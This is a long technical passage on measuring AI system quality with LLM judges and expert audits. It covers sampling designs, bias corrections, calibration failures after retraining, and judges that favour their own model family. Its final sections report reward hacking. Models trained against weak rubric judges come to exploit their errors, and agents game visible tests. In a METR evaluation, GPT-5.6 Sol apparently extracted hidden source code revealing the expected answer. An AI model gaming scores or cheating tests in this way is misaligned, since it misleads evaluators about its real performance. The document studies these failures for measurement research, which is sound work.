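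The experiments don't settle the matter either. Wang reports that the correlation between a model's confidence and the size of its calibration gap was usually not significant (80% of results according to the abstract, 89% according to the results section). For the three models on MMLU, the correlations were 0.39 to 0.53. Correlations that large are non-significant only when there are few data points, so the test could easily have missed a real relation.

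### Auditing only the flagged cases

Having experts read only the answers that the judge marks as failing is a good way to find faults to fix, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how common those faults are.

The judge in the running example fails 2,000 of the 10,000 answers. Experts would pass about 42% of these, or 833. An evaluator who audits only flagged answers and counts all 8,000 others as good would estimate a pass rate of 88.3%, five points above the true 83.3%. The difference comes from the 500 bad answers that the judge passes, which no expert sees.

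An audit that samples only answers the judge failed can't measure the judge's error rates either. The judge will appear to fail every bad answer (100% specificity) and pass none of the good ones (zero sensitivity).

Experts can still concentrate on flagged answers if they also read some unflagged ones. The evaluator then weights each audited answer by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose experts audit 100 answers from each group and get these typical results.

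| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Audited | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 80 | 1 in 20 |
| Failures found | 6 | 58 |
| Weight of each audited case | 80 | 20 |
| Estimated bad answers | 480 | 1,160 |

The experts found 64 failures in 200 audits, which is a pass rate of 68% if every case counts equally. Weighting the cases gives a total of 1,640 bad answers out of 10,000, or a pass rate of 83.6%, which is close to the true value.

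The weights remove the bias only if every case had some chance of being selected for audit. If answers that the judge passed could never be selected, the sample contains none of them, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

### Dividing the audits between groups

Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups and draws a set number at random from each. The best number to draw from a group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.24 among answers the judge passes and 0.49 among those it fails, so a failed answer should be about twice as likely to be audited. With 200 audits, 133 should go to passed answers and 67 to failed ones.

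| How evaluators choose the 200 audits | Average estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| At random, without the judge | 83.3% | ±5.2 points |
| At random, with PPI++ | 83.3% | ±4.3 points |
| 133 passed and 67 failed, weighted | 83.3% | ±4.1 points |
| 10 passed and 190 failed, weighted | 83.3% | ±12 points |
| 200 failed, counting all others as good | 88.3% | ±1.4 points |

The best division makes 200 audits as informative as about 325, compared with about 290 for a random sample and PPI++. The gain is small, but it requires only some planning. Concentrating too heavily on flagged answers is far worse than sampling at random. If experts read only 10 of the answers that the judge passed, a single failure among them counts as 800 bad answers and moves the estimate by eight points. Auditing only flagged cases gives the narrowest interval in the table, but that interval is centred on the wrong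 value.

Even with stratified sampling, there is a limit to how many labels a judge can save. Dorner and colleagues found that for frontier models, adding a judge to a stratified sample rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.

### Choosing the most uncertain cases

Uncertainty-driven sampling gives each case its own chance of being audited. Zrnic and Candès's 2024 version makes that chance proportional to the expected size of the proxy's error on the case. The estimate starts from the predictions for all cases and adds the errors that experts find, each divided by its case's chance of selection. With only two grades, as in the running example, this method divides the audits between the grades in the same way as the best stratified sample. A finer score could do better if it accurately showed which verdicts were doubtful.

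Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, found little benefit from choosing cases by uncertainty. Zrnic and Candès had set the chance of selection halfway between an uncertainty-based rule and a constant. Sfyraki and Wang reran the code on the same post-election survey with different mixtures, and ignoring uncertainty completely gave slightly narrower intervals. The constant rule was also about as good as the mixture, and often better, on two other real datasets (politeness scores and wine ratings) and a synthetic one.

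They also compared a new rule that adjusts the chance of selection using past results, without looking at the current case. That chance quickly settled at the highest constant value the labelling budget allowed, and the rule performed about as well as the uncertainty-based one. Both beat random sampling that used a fixed prediction model. Since the new rule was close to random sampling, most of its advantage probably came from updating the model as labels arrived, and little from the choice of cases.

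The paper's theory explains why a rule that can't look at the current case should use a constant. Only the experiments suggest that looking at the case doesn't help. None of their datasets involved expert audits of AI systems, but the result fits the arithmetic of the running example, where even the ideal choice of cases adds little.

Uncertainty-driven sampling can also do harm if the uncertainty estimates are poor. It rarely selects cases for expert audit where the proxy is confidently wrong, and it gives a very large weight to those it does select. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) gives an example in which uncertainty-driven sampling produced a smaller effective sample than uniform sampling. The paper proposes estimating how good the uncertainty estimates are and moving the selection probabilities towards uniform when the estimates are poor.

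It also matters whether the audit is meant to measure a system's pass rate or how well a judge agrees with people. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues studied the latter in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*. They tested seven ways of choosing cases and report up to 41% better precision than with random samples, though the typical gain may be much smaller.

### Letting early results guide later audits

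Evaluators may want to use the first verdicts to decide which cases experts read next. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) warns that ordinary error bars may then fail, because the cases are no longer independent draws. The paper presents a method that chooses questions adaptively and is designed to keep coverage valid. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) draws cases without replacement, because sampling with replacement may waste audits on repeated cases.

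Public leaderboards have this problem on a large scale. They often collect more votes on new or closely matched models, and even then the rankings can be very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's maths leaderboard, in which the top model's plausible ranks ranged from 1 to 29.

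Sargent and colleagues show that ignoring the unequal chances of selection can produce the wrong ranking, however many votes people cast, if the statistical model behind the ranking is not exactly right. Their method weights each vote by the inverse of its chance of selection and uses an LLM judge to reduce the remaining noise. In synthetic experiments, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. A platform with a better judge can do less random sampling, but it must always do some unless the judge is perfect. An evaluator who keeps auditing the same suspicious kinds of answers must also audit some answers at random.

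### Finding rare failures and ruling them out

The choice of cases matters much more when failures are rare, and a judge can then be far more useful for choosing cases than for correcting a random sample. Suppose 50 of 10,000 answers are bad, and the judge flags 500 answers, including 45 of the bad ones. If experts audit 200 answers at random, PPI++ makes the estimate as precise as one from about 217 random audits. If they instead audit 80 flagged answers and 120 of the other 9,500, the weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 760 random audits.

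This helps estimate the failure rate, but not rule out a higher one. The 120 audits of unflagged answers will probably find no failures. By the rule of three, up to 2.5% of the unflagged answers (more than 230) could then still be bad. The usual standard error would not reflect this uncertainty, because a group with no observed failures adds nothing to it.

To avoid reading thousands of unflagged answers, an evaluator needs other evidence of how often the judge misses failures. For example, the evaluator could collect 100 known failures and count how many the judge catches. If it catches 90, and experts find 45 failures among the 500 flagged answers, the estimated total is 45/0.9, or 50 failures. Reading all 500 flagged answers would take 125 hours instead of 750. But the estimate is right only if the judge catches the system's own failures at the same rate as the collected ones.

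## Why calibration fails when the audited system is retrained

Soon after an update, the developer has thousands of new scores but no new expert verdicts, and so may keep using the old calibration. This is a stale correction: it combines the new version's scores with the error rates, audited pass rate or calibration function from the old version's audit. Whether it is still right on average depends on what the update changed.

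### What an update can change

Users may start asking different questions around the time of an update. The share of good answers usually changes, because most updates are meant to raise it. The kind of mistakes can change too. A new version might make fewer obvious errors and more plausible ones, which a judge is less likely to catch. The judge may also change, since it often runs on a commercial model that the vendor replaces.

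| What changes | Stale Rogan-Gladen | Stale PPI or PPI++ | Stale calibration function f |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | Unbiased only if the judge's error rates are the same for every kind of input | Usually biased, because the audited pass rate reflects the old mix and the scores correct only part of the difference | Unbiased if f includes the features whose mix changed, and a given score and features still mean the same |
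| Only the share of good answers | Unbiased, because it takes only the error rates from the audit | Biased towards the old pass rate | Biased towards the old pass rate, because the chance that a passed answer is good has changed |
| The kind of mistakes, and so sensitivity or specificity | Biased, and a low J makes the bias larger | Biased, because the scores no longer track the verdicts as before | Biased, because the same score now means something different |
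| The judge | Biased until the new judge regrades the audited answers | Biased until the new judge regrades the audited answers | Biased until the new judge regrades the audited answers |

The judge's error rates can change when the inputs change, even if the judge and the system stay the same. Suppose the judge in the running example catches 80% of bad answers to everyday questions but only 40% of bad answers to specialist ones. If three quarters of the bad answers concern everyday questions, its overall specificity is 0.70. If specialist questions become more common and account for three quarters of the bad answers, its specificity drops to 0.50.

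Statisticians call a change in the mix of cases covariate shift when experts would still give the same verdicts on the same kind of case. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies the reuse of judge calibrations across subject areas, describes the standard remedy, which is to give more weight to audited cases of the kinds that have become more common. This works only if the old audit included every kind that now occurs, so it can't help with specialist answers if the experts never read any.

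A judge's performance seems to depend heavily on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 models as judges and found that some moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another. The pass rate can also drift even when the system hasn't been changed. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) covered 19 open-source models and 12 benchmarks, and found that recent evaluations consistently predicted near-future performance better than older ones.

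A calibration learned on one system can be biased on another, even with identical prompts, if the new system writes in a style that the judge overrates. Landesberg and Narayan call this kind of bias a failure of transport and distinguish it from a shift in the prompts. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows that even without retraining, changing only the model's inference settings can change the distribution of the scores used for calibration.

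### When only the pass rate changes

Lee and colleagues let the system's pass rate change between the audit and the new batch, but assume that the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers stay the same. The Rogan-Gladen estimator then stays unbiased, because it uses only those error rates from the audit.

Suppose the true pass rate in the running example falls from 83.3% to 70%, while sensitivity stays at 0.90 and specificity at 0.70. Out of every 100 answers, the judge passes 63 good ones and 9 bad ones, for an observed pass rate of 72%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is (0.72 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 70%, which matches the true pass rate.

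A calibration function can fail after retraining because the chance that a passed answer is good depends on the share of all the system's answers that are good. In the old version, 94% of passed answers and 42% of failed ones were good. In the new version, these shares are 87.5% and 25%. A function calibrated on the old version still uses 94% and 42%, so it overestimates the share of good answers in the new version, putting it at 79%.

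Stale PPI++ gives the same 79%, because with pass/fail grades it amounts to the same calculation. Plain PPI assumes instead that the judge's average error is unchanged. The old scores were 3.3 points too low, so PPI adds 3.3 points to the new 72% and reports about 75%, even though the new scores are two points too high.

Even so, Rogan-Gladen is not always the safest choice for an updated system. Suppose the developer starts sending the system harder questions and the judge's pass rate falls to 60%, but 94% of passed answers and 42% of failed ones are good, as before. The true pass rate is then 73%. The stale function gives this figure, while Rogan-Gladen gives 50%. To choose between them, an evaluator has to know whether it was the share of good answers within each grade that stayed fixed, or the judge's error rates on good and bad answers.

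Lee and colleagues justify their assumption by pointing out that evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompt for the audited cases and the new ones. That keeps the judge fixed, but the judge's error rates also depend on which mistakes the system makes. They suggest measuring error rates separately for features such as length, which helps only if the evaluator knows which features matter.

### A fall of 13 points that looks like one

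Now suppose the new version's mistakes are also more plausible, so the judge's specificity drops from 0.70 to 0.50. The true pass rate is again 70%. Out of every 100 answers, the judge still passes 63 of the 70 good ones, but it now passes 15 of the 30 bad ones, so it passes 78% overall. The table assumes that the sample from the old audit was typical.

| | Old version | New version, specificity still 0.70 | New version, specificity 0.50 |
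|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 83% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 72% | 78% |
| Stale Rogan-Gladen | 83% | 70% | 80% |
| Stale PPI | 83% | 75% | 81% |
| Stale PPI++ or calibration function | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The true fall is 13 points, but Rogan-Gladen estimates a fall of about three and PPI++ a fall of about one. Both confidence intervals also miss the true value of 70%. The Rogan-Gladen interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The PPI++ interval is narrower, from about 78% to 87%, even though its estimate is further from the true value.

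Scoring more answers wouldn't reveal the mistake, because several combinations of true pass rate and judge specificity produce the same 78% reported pass rate. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.90, the true pass rate could be 80% with a specificity of 0.70, 70% with a specificity of 0.50, or 60% with a specificity of 0.40.

An update that improves the system can cause the same kind of error. In the old version, about 17 of every 100 answers were bad, and the judge caught roughly 12 of them. Suppose the developer fixes half of those 12 and none of the five the judge missed. The true pass rate rises to 89%, but specificity falls to 0.54 because the judge misses a larger share of the remaining mistakes. The stale Rogan-Gladen estimate is 92%, and the stale PPI++ estimate is 86%. This pattern seems likely because the mistakes that automated checks catch are the easiest to fix. Training the system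 directly on the judge's scores can shift its mistakes much further towards the ones the judge misses.

### How a low J amplifies the error

Fiedler derives a formula for the bias of a Rogan-Gladen estimate that uses another system's error rates:

bias = [θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J

Here θ is the new system's true pass rate, Δq1 and Δq0 are the new sensitivity and specificity minus the old ones, and J is the old system's value. In the example, sensitivity hasn't changed and specificity has fallen by 0.20, so the judge wrongly passes an extra 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of all answers. Dividing by J = 0.60 gives a bias of 10 points. If J were 0.30, the bias would be 20 points.

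The judge's scores differ by less than the real differences in quality. Dividing by J is meant to correct this by scaling the differences up, but it also scales up any change in the judge's behaviour.

Switching estimators doesn't avoid this. Fiedler shows that PPI++ with another model's labels can be unbiased after a change in the pass rate only if λ, the share of the score difference it carries over, equals 1/J, which makes it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The stale PPI++ in the example keeps its usual λ of about 0.51, so it amplifies less than Rogan-Gladen, but its estimate stays too close to the old pass rate.

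When two systems share one calibration, the estimated difference between them is the difference in their raw scores divided by J. If the judge is better than chance, the correction therefore can't change which system appears better. If the worse system has the higher raw score, it will also have the higher corrected score, by a wider margin.

As diagnostics, Fiedler proposes measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference between the two values, ΔJ, with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, that is a strong warning against sharing the calibration, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

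In Fiedler's simulations, one model was truly five points better than the other, and the judge recognised right answers as reliably as wrong ones. With a ΔJ of just 0.05, intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference too rarely, even at moderate values of J. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was more biased and had worse coverage than the raw scores. PPI++ with labels for each model kept coverage close to the intended 95%, though Fiedler notes that the simulations favoured such methods.

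### The MMLU-Pro comparison

Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The shared correction used labels for Qwen only, as if Qwen were the current system and Gemma a challenger with no budget for labels. Similarly, a developer who has audited only the old version of a system has no labels for the retrained one.

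On biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points better. The table gives the estimated difference in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for both models | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
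| PPI++, labels for both models | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse. It divided −12.7 by 0.38, Mistral Large's J on Qwen's answers, which gives about −33. The mismatch came mostly from sensitivity, since Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The correction counted those extra rejections as evidence that Gemma was less accurate.

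Both ΔJ intervals excluded zero here, which was a clear warning. PPI++ did best while using no more labels in total than the shared correction, which suggests splitting a limited labelling budget between the two systems. But it overestimated Gemma's lead. The PPI++ interval excludes the true difference when Mistral Large is the judge and only just includes it when Gemma 4 31B is. With twice as many labels, the intervals for both judges exclude it. PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled questions when the judge is this poor, so an unlucky choice of questions may explain the overestimate.

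On mathematics, the shared correction failed even though the diagnostics looked fine and both ΔJ intervals included zero. The models were practically tied, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both estimates excluded a tie.

ΔJ can also be zero when the estimate is biased, which follows from Fiedler's own formula. If a judge is more lenient towards the new system, sensitivity rises and specificity falls. These changes cancel in ΔJ but add up in the bias. With a J of 0.60, a 0.05 rise in sensitivity and a 0.05 fall in specificity leave ΔJ at zero but bias the estimate by eight percentage points, whatever the true pass rate.

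Something like this happened on the engineering questions. Mistral Large's specificity was 0.16 lower for Gemma than for Qwen, and its sensitivity was 0.06 higher. The ΔJ interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 20.8 points ahead when the true lead was 1.2. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore better than relying on ΔJ.

Some of what Fiedler counts as judge error may occur because the judge and the answer key measure different things. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the key records only whether the final answer was right. A judge that rejects a correct answer because the reasoning is thin counts as wrong, although an expert might agree with the judge. If Gemma's reasoning was often thinner, that could explain part of the gap in sensitivity.

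### Different models and successive versions

Fiedler compared Gemma and Qwen, which come from different companies. A retrained version of a system will often resemble its predecessor more closely than Gemma resembles Qwen, so the judge's error rates may change less. Studies in which experts check a judge before and after the same system is retrained are hard to find, so nobody can say with much confidence how large the change usually is.

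The judge's error can differ only slightly even between models from different companies. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded four frontier models' answers to questions about obscure facts, and three graduate students graded the same answers. The judge overrated every model, but only by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Correcting one model's score with the error measured on another would therefore leave an error of at most 1.1 points. Style probably influences the judge less when it grades factual answers against fixed criteria.

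The closest evidence on successive versions comes from classifiers that detect AI-written text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) trained detectors on scientific abstracts rewritten by a vendor's earlier models and tested them on rewrites by later ones. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on the calibration abstracts, the detectors caught 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of those by Muse Glimmer, a recent model from Meta. These rates give a J of about 0.53 for GPT-5 and 0.09 for Muse Glimmer.

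The researchers didn't need an expert, because they knew which abstracts a model had rewritten. To see how such a drop affects a stale correction, suppose Muse Glimmer rewrote 30% of a journal's abstracts. The detector would flag 7.7% of all the abstracts. An editor who believed that the detector still caught 90% of rewrites would correct this figure to about 3%. This is probably a severe case, because writing style may change more between model generations than the correctness of answers does.

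### When the judge changes

A new judge can change the scores even if the system's answers stay the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in models that mark essays. The judge's severity shifted in all five, and its agreement with human marks clearly changed in four, rising in two and falling in two. The models ran on a hosted platform, so changes in the software around them may have contributed.

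Some disagreement between versions is noise, because a judge can give different verdicts when it grades the same answer twice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that, beyond this noise, a version change raised the share of changed verdicts by 12 percentage points for a Qwen judge and 35 for a Gemma judge. Newer judges aren't reliably better either, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no dependable gain in accuracy across successive releases of the MiniMax model. Even two judges with equal accuracy can have different sensitivity and specificity, so a correction estimated for one can't safely be applied to the other.

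Scores can also change when a test suite is updated. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) applied updated grading criteria to 800 old runs of airline tasks from the agent benchmark τ²-bench. The new criteria reversed 77 verdicts, changed the models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points, and swapped the ranks of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The release notes listed the change but didn't draw attention to it.

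Recalibrating takes much less expert time when the judge changes than when the system does. As Fiedler notes, the new judge can grade the answers that experts have already audited, which gives new error rates without new expert verdicts. In the running example, that takes 200 automated scores instead of 50 hours of expert time. It works only if the evaluator kept the audited answers and knows that the judge changed. A vendor may replace the model without changing its public name, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns can break the record of what produced each score. And if the system changed as well, the old answers can't be used to measure how the new judge grades the new version's mistakes.

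### Judges that favour their own family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's outputs too favourably. The bias often extends to other models from the same developer. If an update moves the system from a model unrelated to the judge to one from the judge's family, the old error rates don't account for this bias, because they were measured on the unrelated model's answers.

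Measuring self-preference is difficult because a model that ranks its own answers first may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of the same answers. A simpler method, measuring the extra support a judge gives its own model family over other families, can mislead badly. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge pairs of answers and found that this extra support mostly reflected how good the family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95.

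They then compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. In all four families, the related judge supported the answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect, although the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs.

Familiarity may explain much of this preference. On average, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to a judge in its own family's answers as in other answers. Accounting for this reduced the preference by 61%, though that doesn't prove predictability causes the preference.

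Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often judges marked a criterion as satisfied when the answer had failed it. This rate is one minus specificity, so a Rogan-Gladen correction can use it. A program could check each criterion, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a given test. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as satisfied in their own outputs than in those of unrelated models.

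In the running example, a 50% increase would take the share of bad answers that the judge passes from 30% to 45%. If the new version's true pass rate is 70%, a Rogan-Gladen correction that still uses the error rates from before retraining would overestimate that rate by 7.5 percentage points.

The effect varied a lot. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, but on instruction-following the effect was statistically significant for only two of the 12 judges. The coding result may arise partly because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing the code could easily misunderstand it again when judging. Specificity is lower whatever the cause, so the cause doesn't affect the correction.

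On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. The reference was a majority vote of five language models, not physicians. Some judges graded their own answers more strictly than other models' answers. A panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias on the instruction-following criteria but didn't remove it.

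Current models show the bias too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Based on the reported figures, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly weakened the preference, so they were probably responding to style or content rather than to a name.

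Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97 positions, but that figure can't be compared directly with the others because the other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, so its own ranking could raise them by at most one position. The study shows that disagreement between judges depends on who wrote the answer, but it can't show which judges are closer to the experts because the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete.

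An evaluator can't tell from a judge's model family how much the judge will favour that family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families and that Llama and Mistral judges didn't, but Awuni and colleagues found a small preference in Llama. Choosing a judge unrelated to both the old and the new version of the system avoids the most obvious risk, but the judge's error rates can still change if retraining changes the system's style and mistakes.

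## When the system is trained on the automated score

Ordinary updates change a system's mistakes as a side effect. Training on a judge's score specifically encourages mistakes that the judge rates highly, because it makes an answer more likely the higher the judge rates it. The trained system therefore produces more good answers, but also more answers that the judge overrates. An audit of the old system would have included few of these overrated answers.

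### Keeping the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a score. A system writes n answers to the same prompt, a judge scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose the true quality of the answers averages 50 points with a variance of 100, and the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error. The error averages zero, also has a variance of 100, and is unrelated to quality. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the kept answer has these averages.

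| Answers to choose from | Expected score | Expected quality | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 64.6 | 57.3 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 12.5 |

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a variance of 200, or a standard deviation of 14.1, so the top score is on average about 25 points above the mean. Half of the variance comes from quality and half from error, so only half of the 25 points is real improvement. If the judge's errors had a variance of 400 instead of 100, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers would raise the expected score to 89.5 but the expected quality only to 57.9.

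Selection improves the answers but makes some calibrations inaccurate. In an audit of random answers, the judge's average error is zero, so plain PPI would make no correction and report a quality of 75 for the best of 16. A calibration function that predicts quality from the score would correctly give 62.5, because choosing answers by their score doesn't change the average quality of answers with a given score. But it would have little data on high scores, since only about eight of 200 random answers would score above 75.

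The same thing happens with pass/fail grades. Suppose the system in the running example retries until the judge passes an answer. If every retry is a fresh draw and all prompts are alike, the true pass rate rises from 83% to 94%. But the judge passes every bad answer that remains, so its specificity on the answers users see is zero. A Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates would estimate a true pass rate of 117%.

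Best-of-n sampling can only choose among answers that the system already writes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely, which can lead it to write kinds of answers that no expert has audited. For these answers, the same score may correspond to a different expert judgment, in which case the calibration function fails too.

### How true quality rises and then falls

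Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

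They related the gold score to the language model's distance from its starting point. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same outputs with the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for four answers and 1.84 for 16. Two curves fitted the gold score R, measured relative to the starting model:

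best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

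The table above doesn't explain the fall in true reward, because quality there keeps rising with the score, just more slowly. Gao and colleagues prove that random errors of this kind can't make true reward fall. They think the main cause is that optimisation takes the outputs outside the range where the reward model was reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may reward length well past the point where length helps.

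Larger reward models were harder to exploit. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for all sizes, but β shrank as the reward model grew, so by the formula true reward peaks later and higher. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the language model itself larger barely changed the distance at which true reward peaked or the gap between the two scores.

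*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's judgments as the reference. Neither study therefore shows how far scores drift from human experts' verdicts.

### Training against LLM judges

Developers now often train models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an LLM judge checks for each answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models not used in training graded the same answers.

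With the weaker judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as satisfied were rejected by all three panel members. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

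Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 39%, since newly credited criteria are probably more often borderline. But the rise to 65% during training is what selection on the judge's errors would produce, and an audit of the starting model could not have measured that rise. The types of error hardly changed. For instance, the judge often accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, and training made such cases more common.

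A better judge doesn't fix a rubric that leaves things out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding.

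*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divergence with the newer Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained it on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on a separate set of health questions. The training judge's score on those questions climbed to 72%. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they kept out of training, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in a judge couldn't cause this divergence, because it would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount.

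The two studies aren't fully independent. Both come largely from Scale AI, and both use GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and language models as the reference. Mahmoud and colleagues report, however, that their panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how well it will hold up when a model is trained against it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems against seven judges, some of which accepted certain patterns of answer that contained no solution. To predict which pattern the model would exploit first, they multiplied how often the model already produced each one by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest product, while the pattern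 the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

On hard problems, the system learned to exploit a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge also accepted the empty patterns more often, but these are too rare among ordinary answers to affect its accuracy much.

Lyu and colleagues had deliberately taught the model to produce the patterns, and control runs without this step showed no exploitation. The experiment therefore shows which flaws a model finds first, but it doesn't measure how often models find one unaided. It also suggests that a random audit may miss a flaw that later takes over. In the main runs, a flaw could take over if the judge initially accepted it in about 0.75% of training answers. A random audit of 200 answers would contain one or two such cases on average, and 22% of such audits would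 contain none.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Models can exploit test suites too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task, as a special case of a false positive. Like ordinary false positives, it lowers the test suite's specificity. Ordinary false positives happen because the tests are incomplete, while in reward hacking the agent exploits a weakness, for example by finding the official solution online.

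*SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' performance on visible tests with their performance on hidden tests that combine the same features. The gap grows with task complexity. The agents try to pass the visible tests while writing the code, so the result shows that making a test the target can distort scores even without retraining.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on what counts as a pass. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model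 it had tested in the same setup.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

All three rows use the same runs and differ only in the rule for interpreting them, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR considers none of the figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

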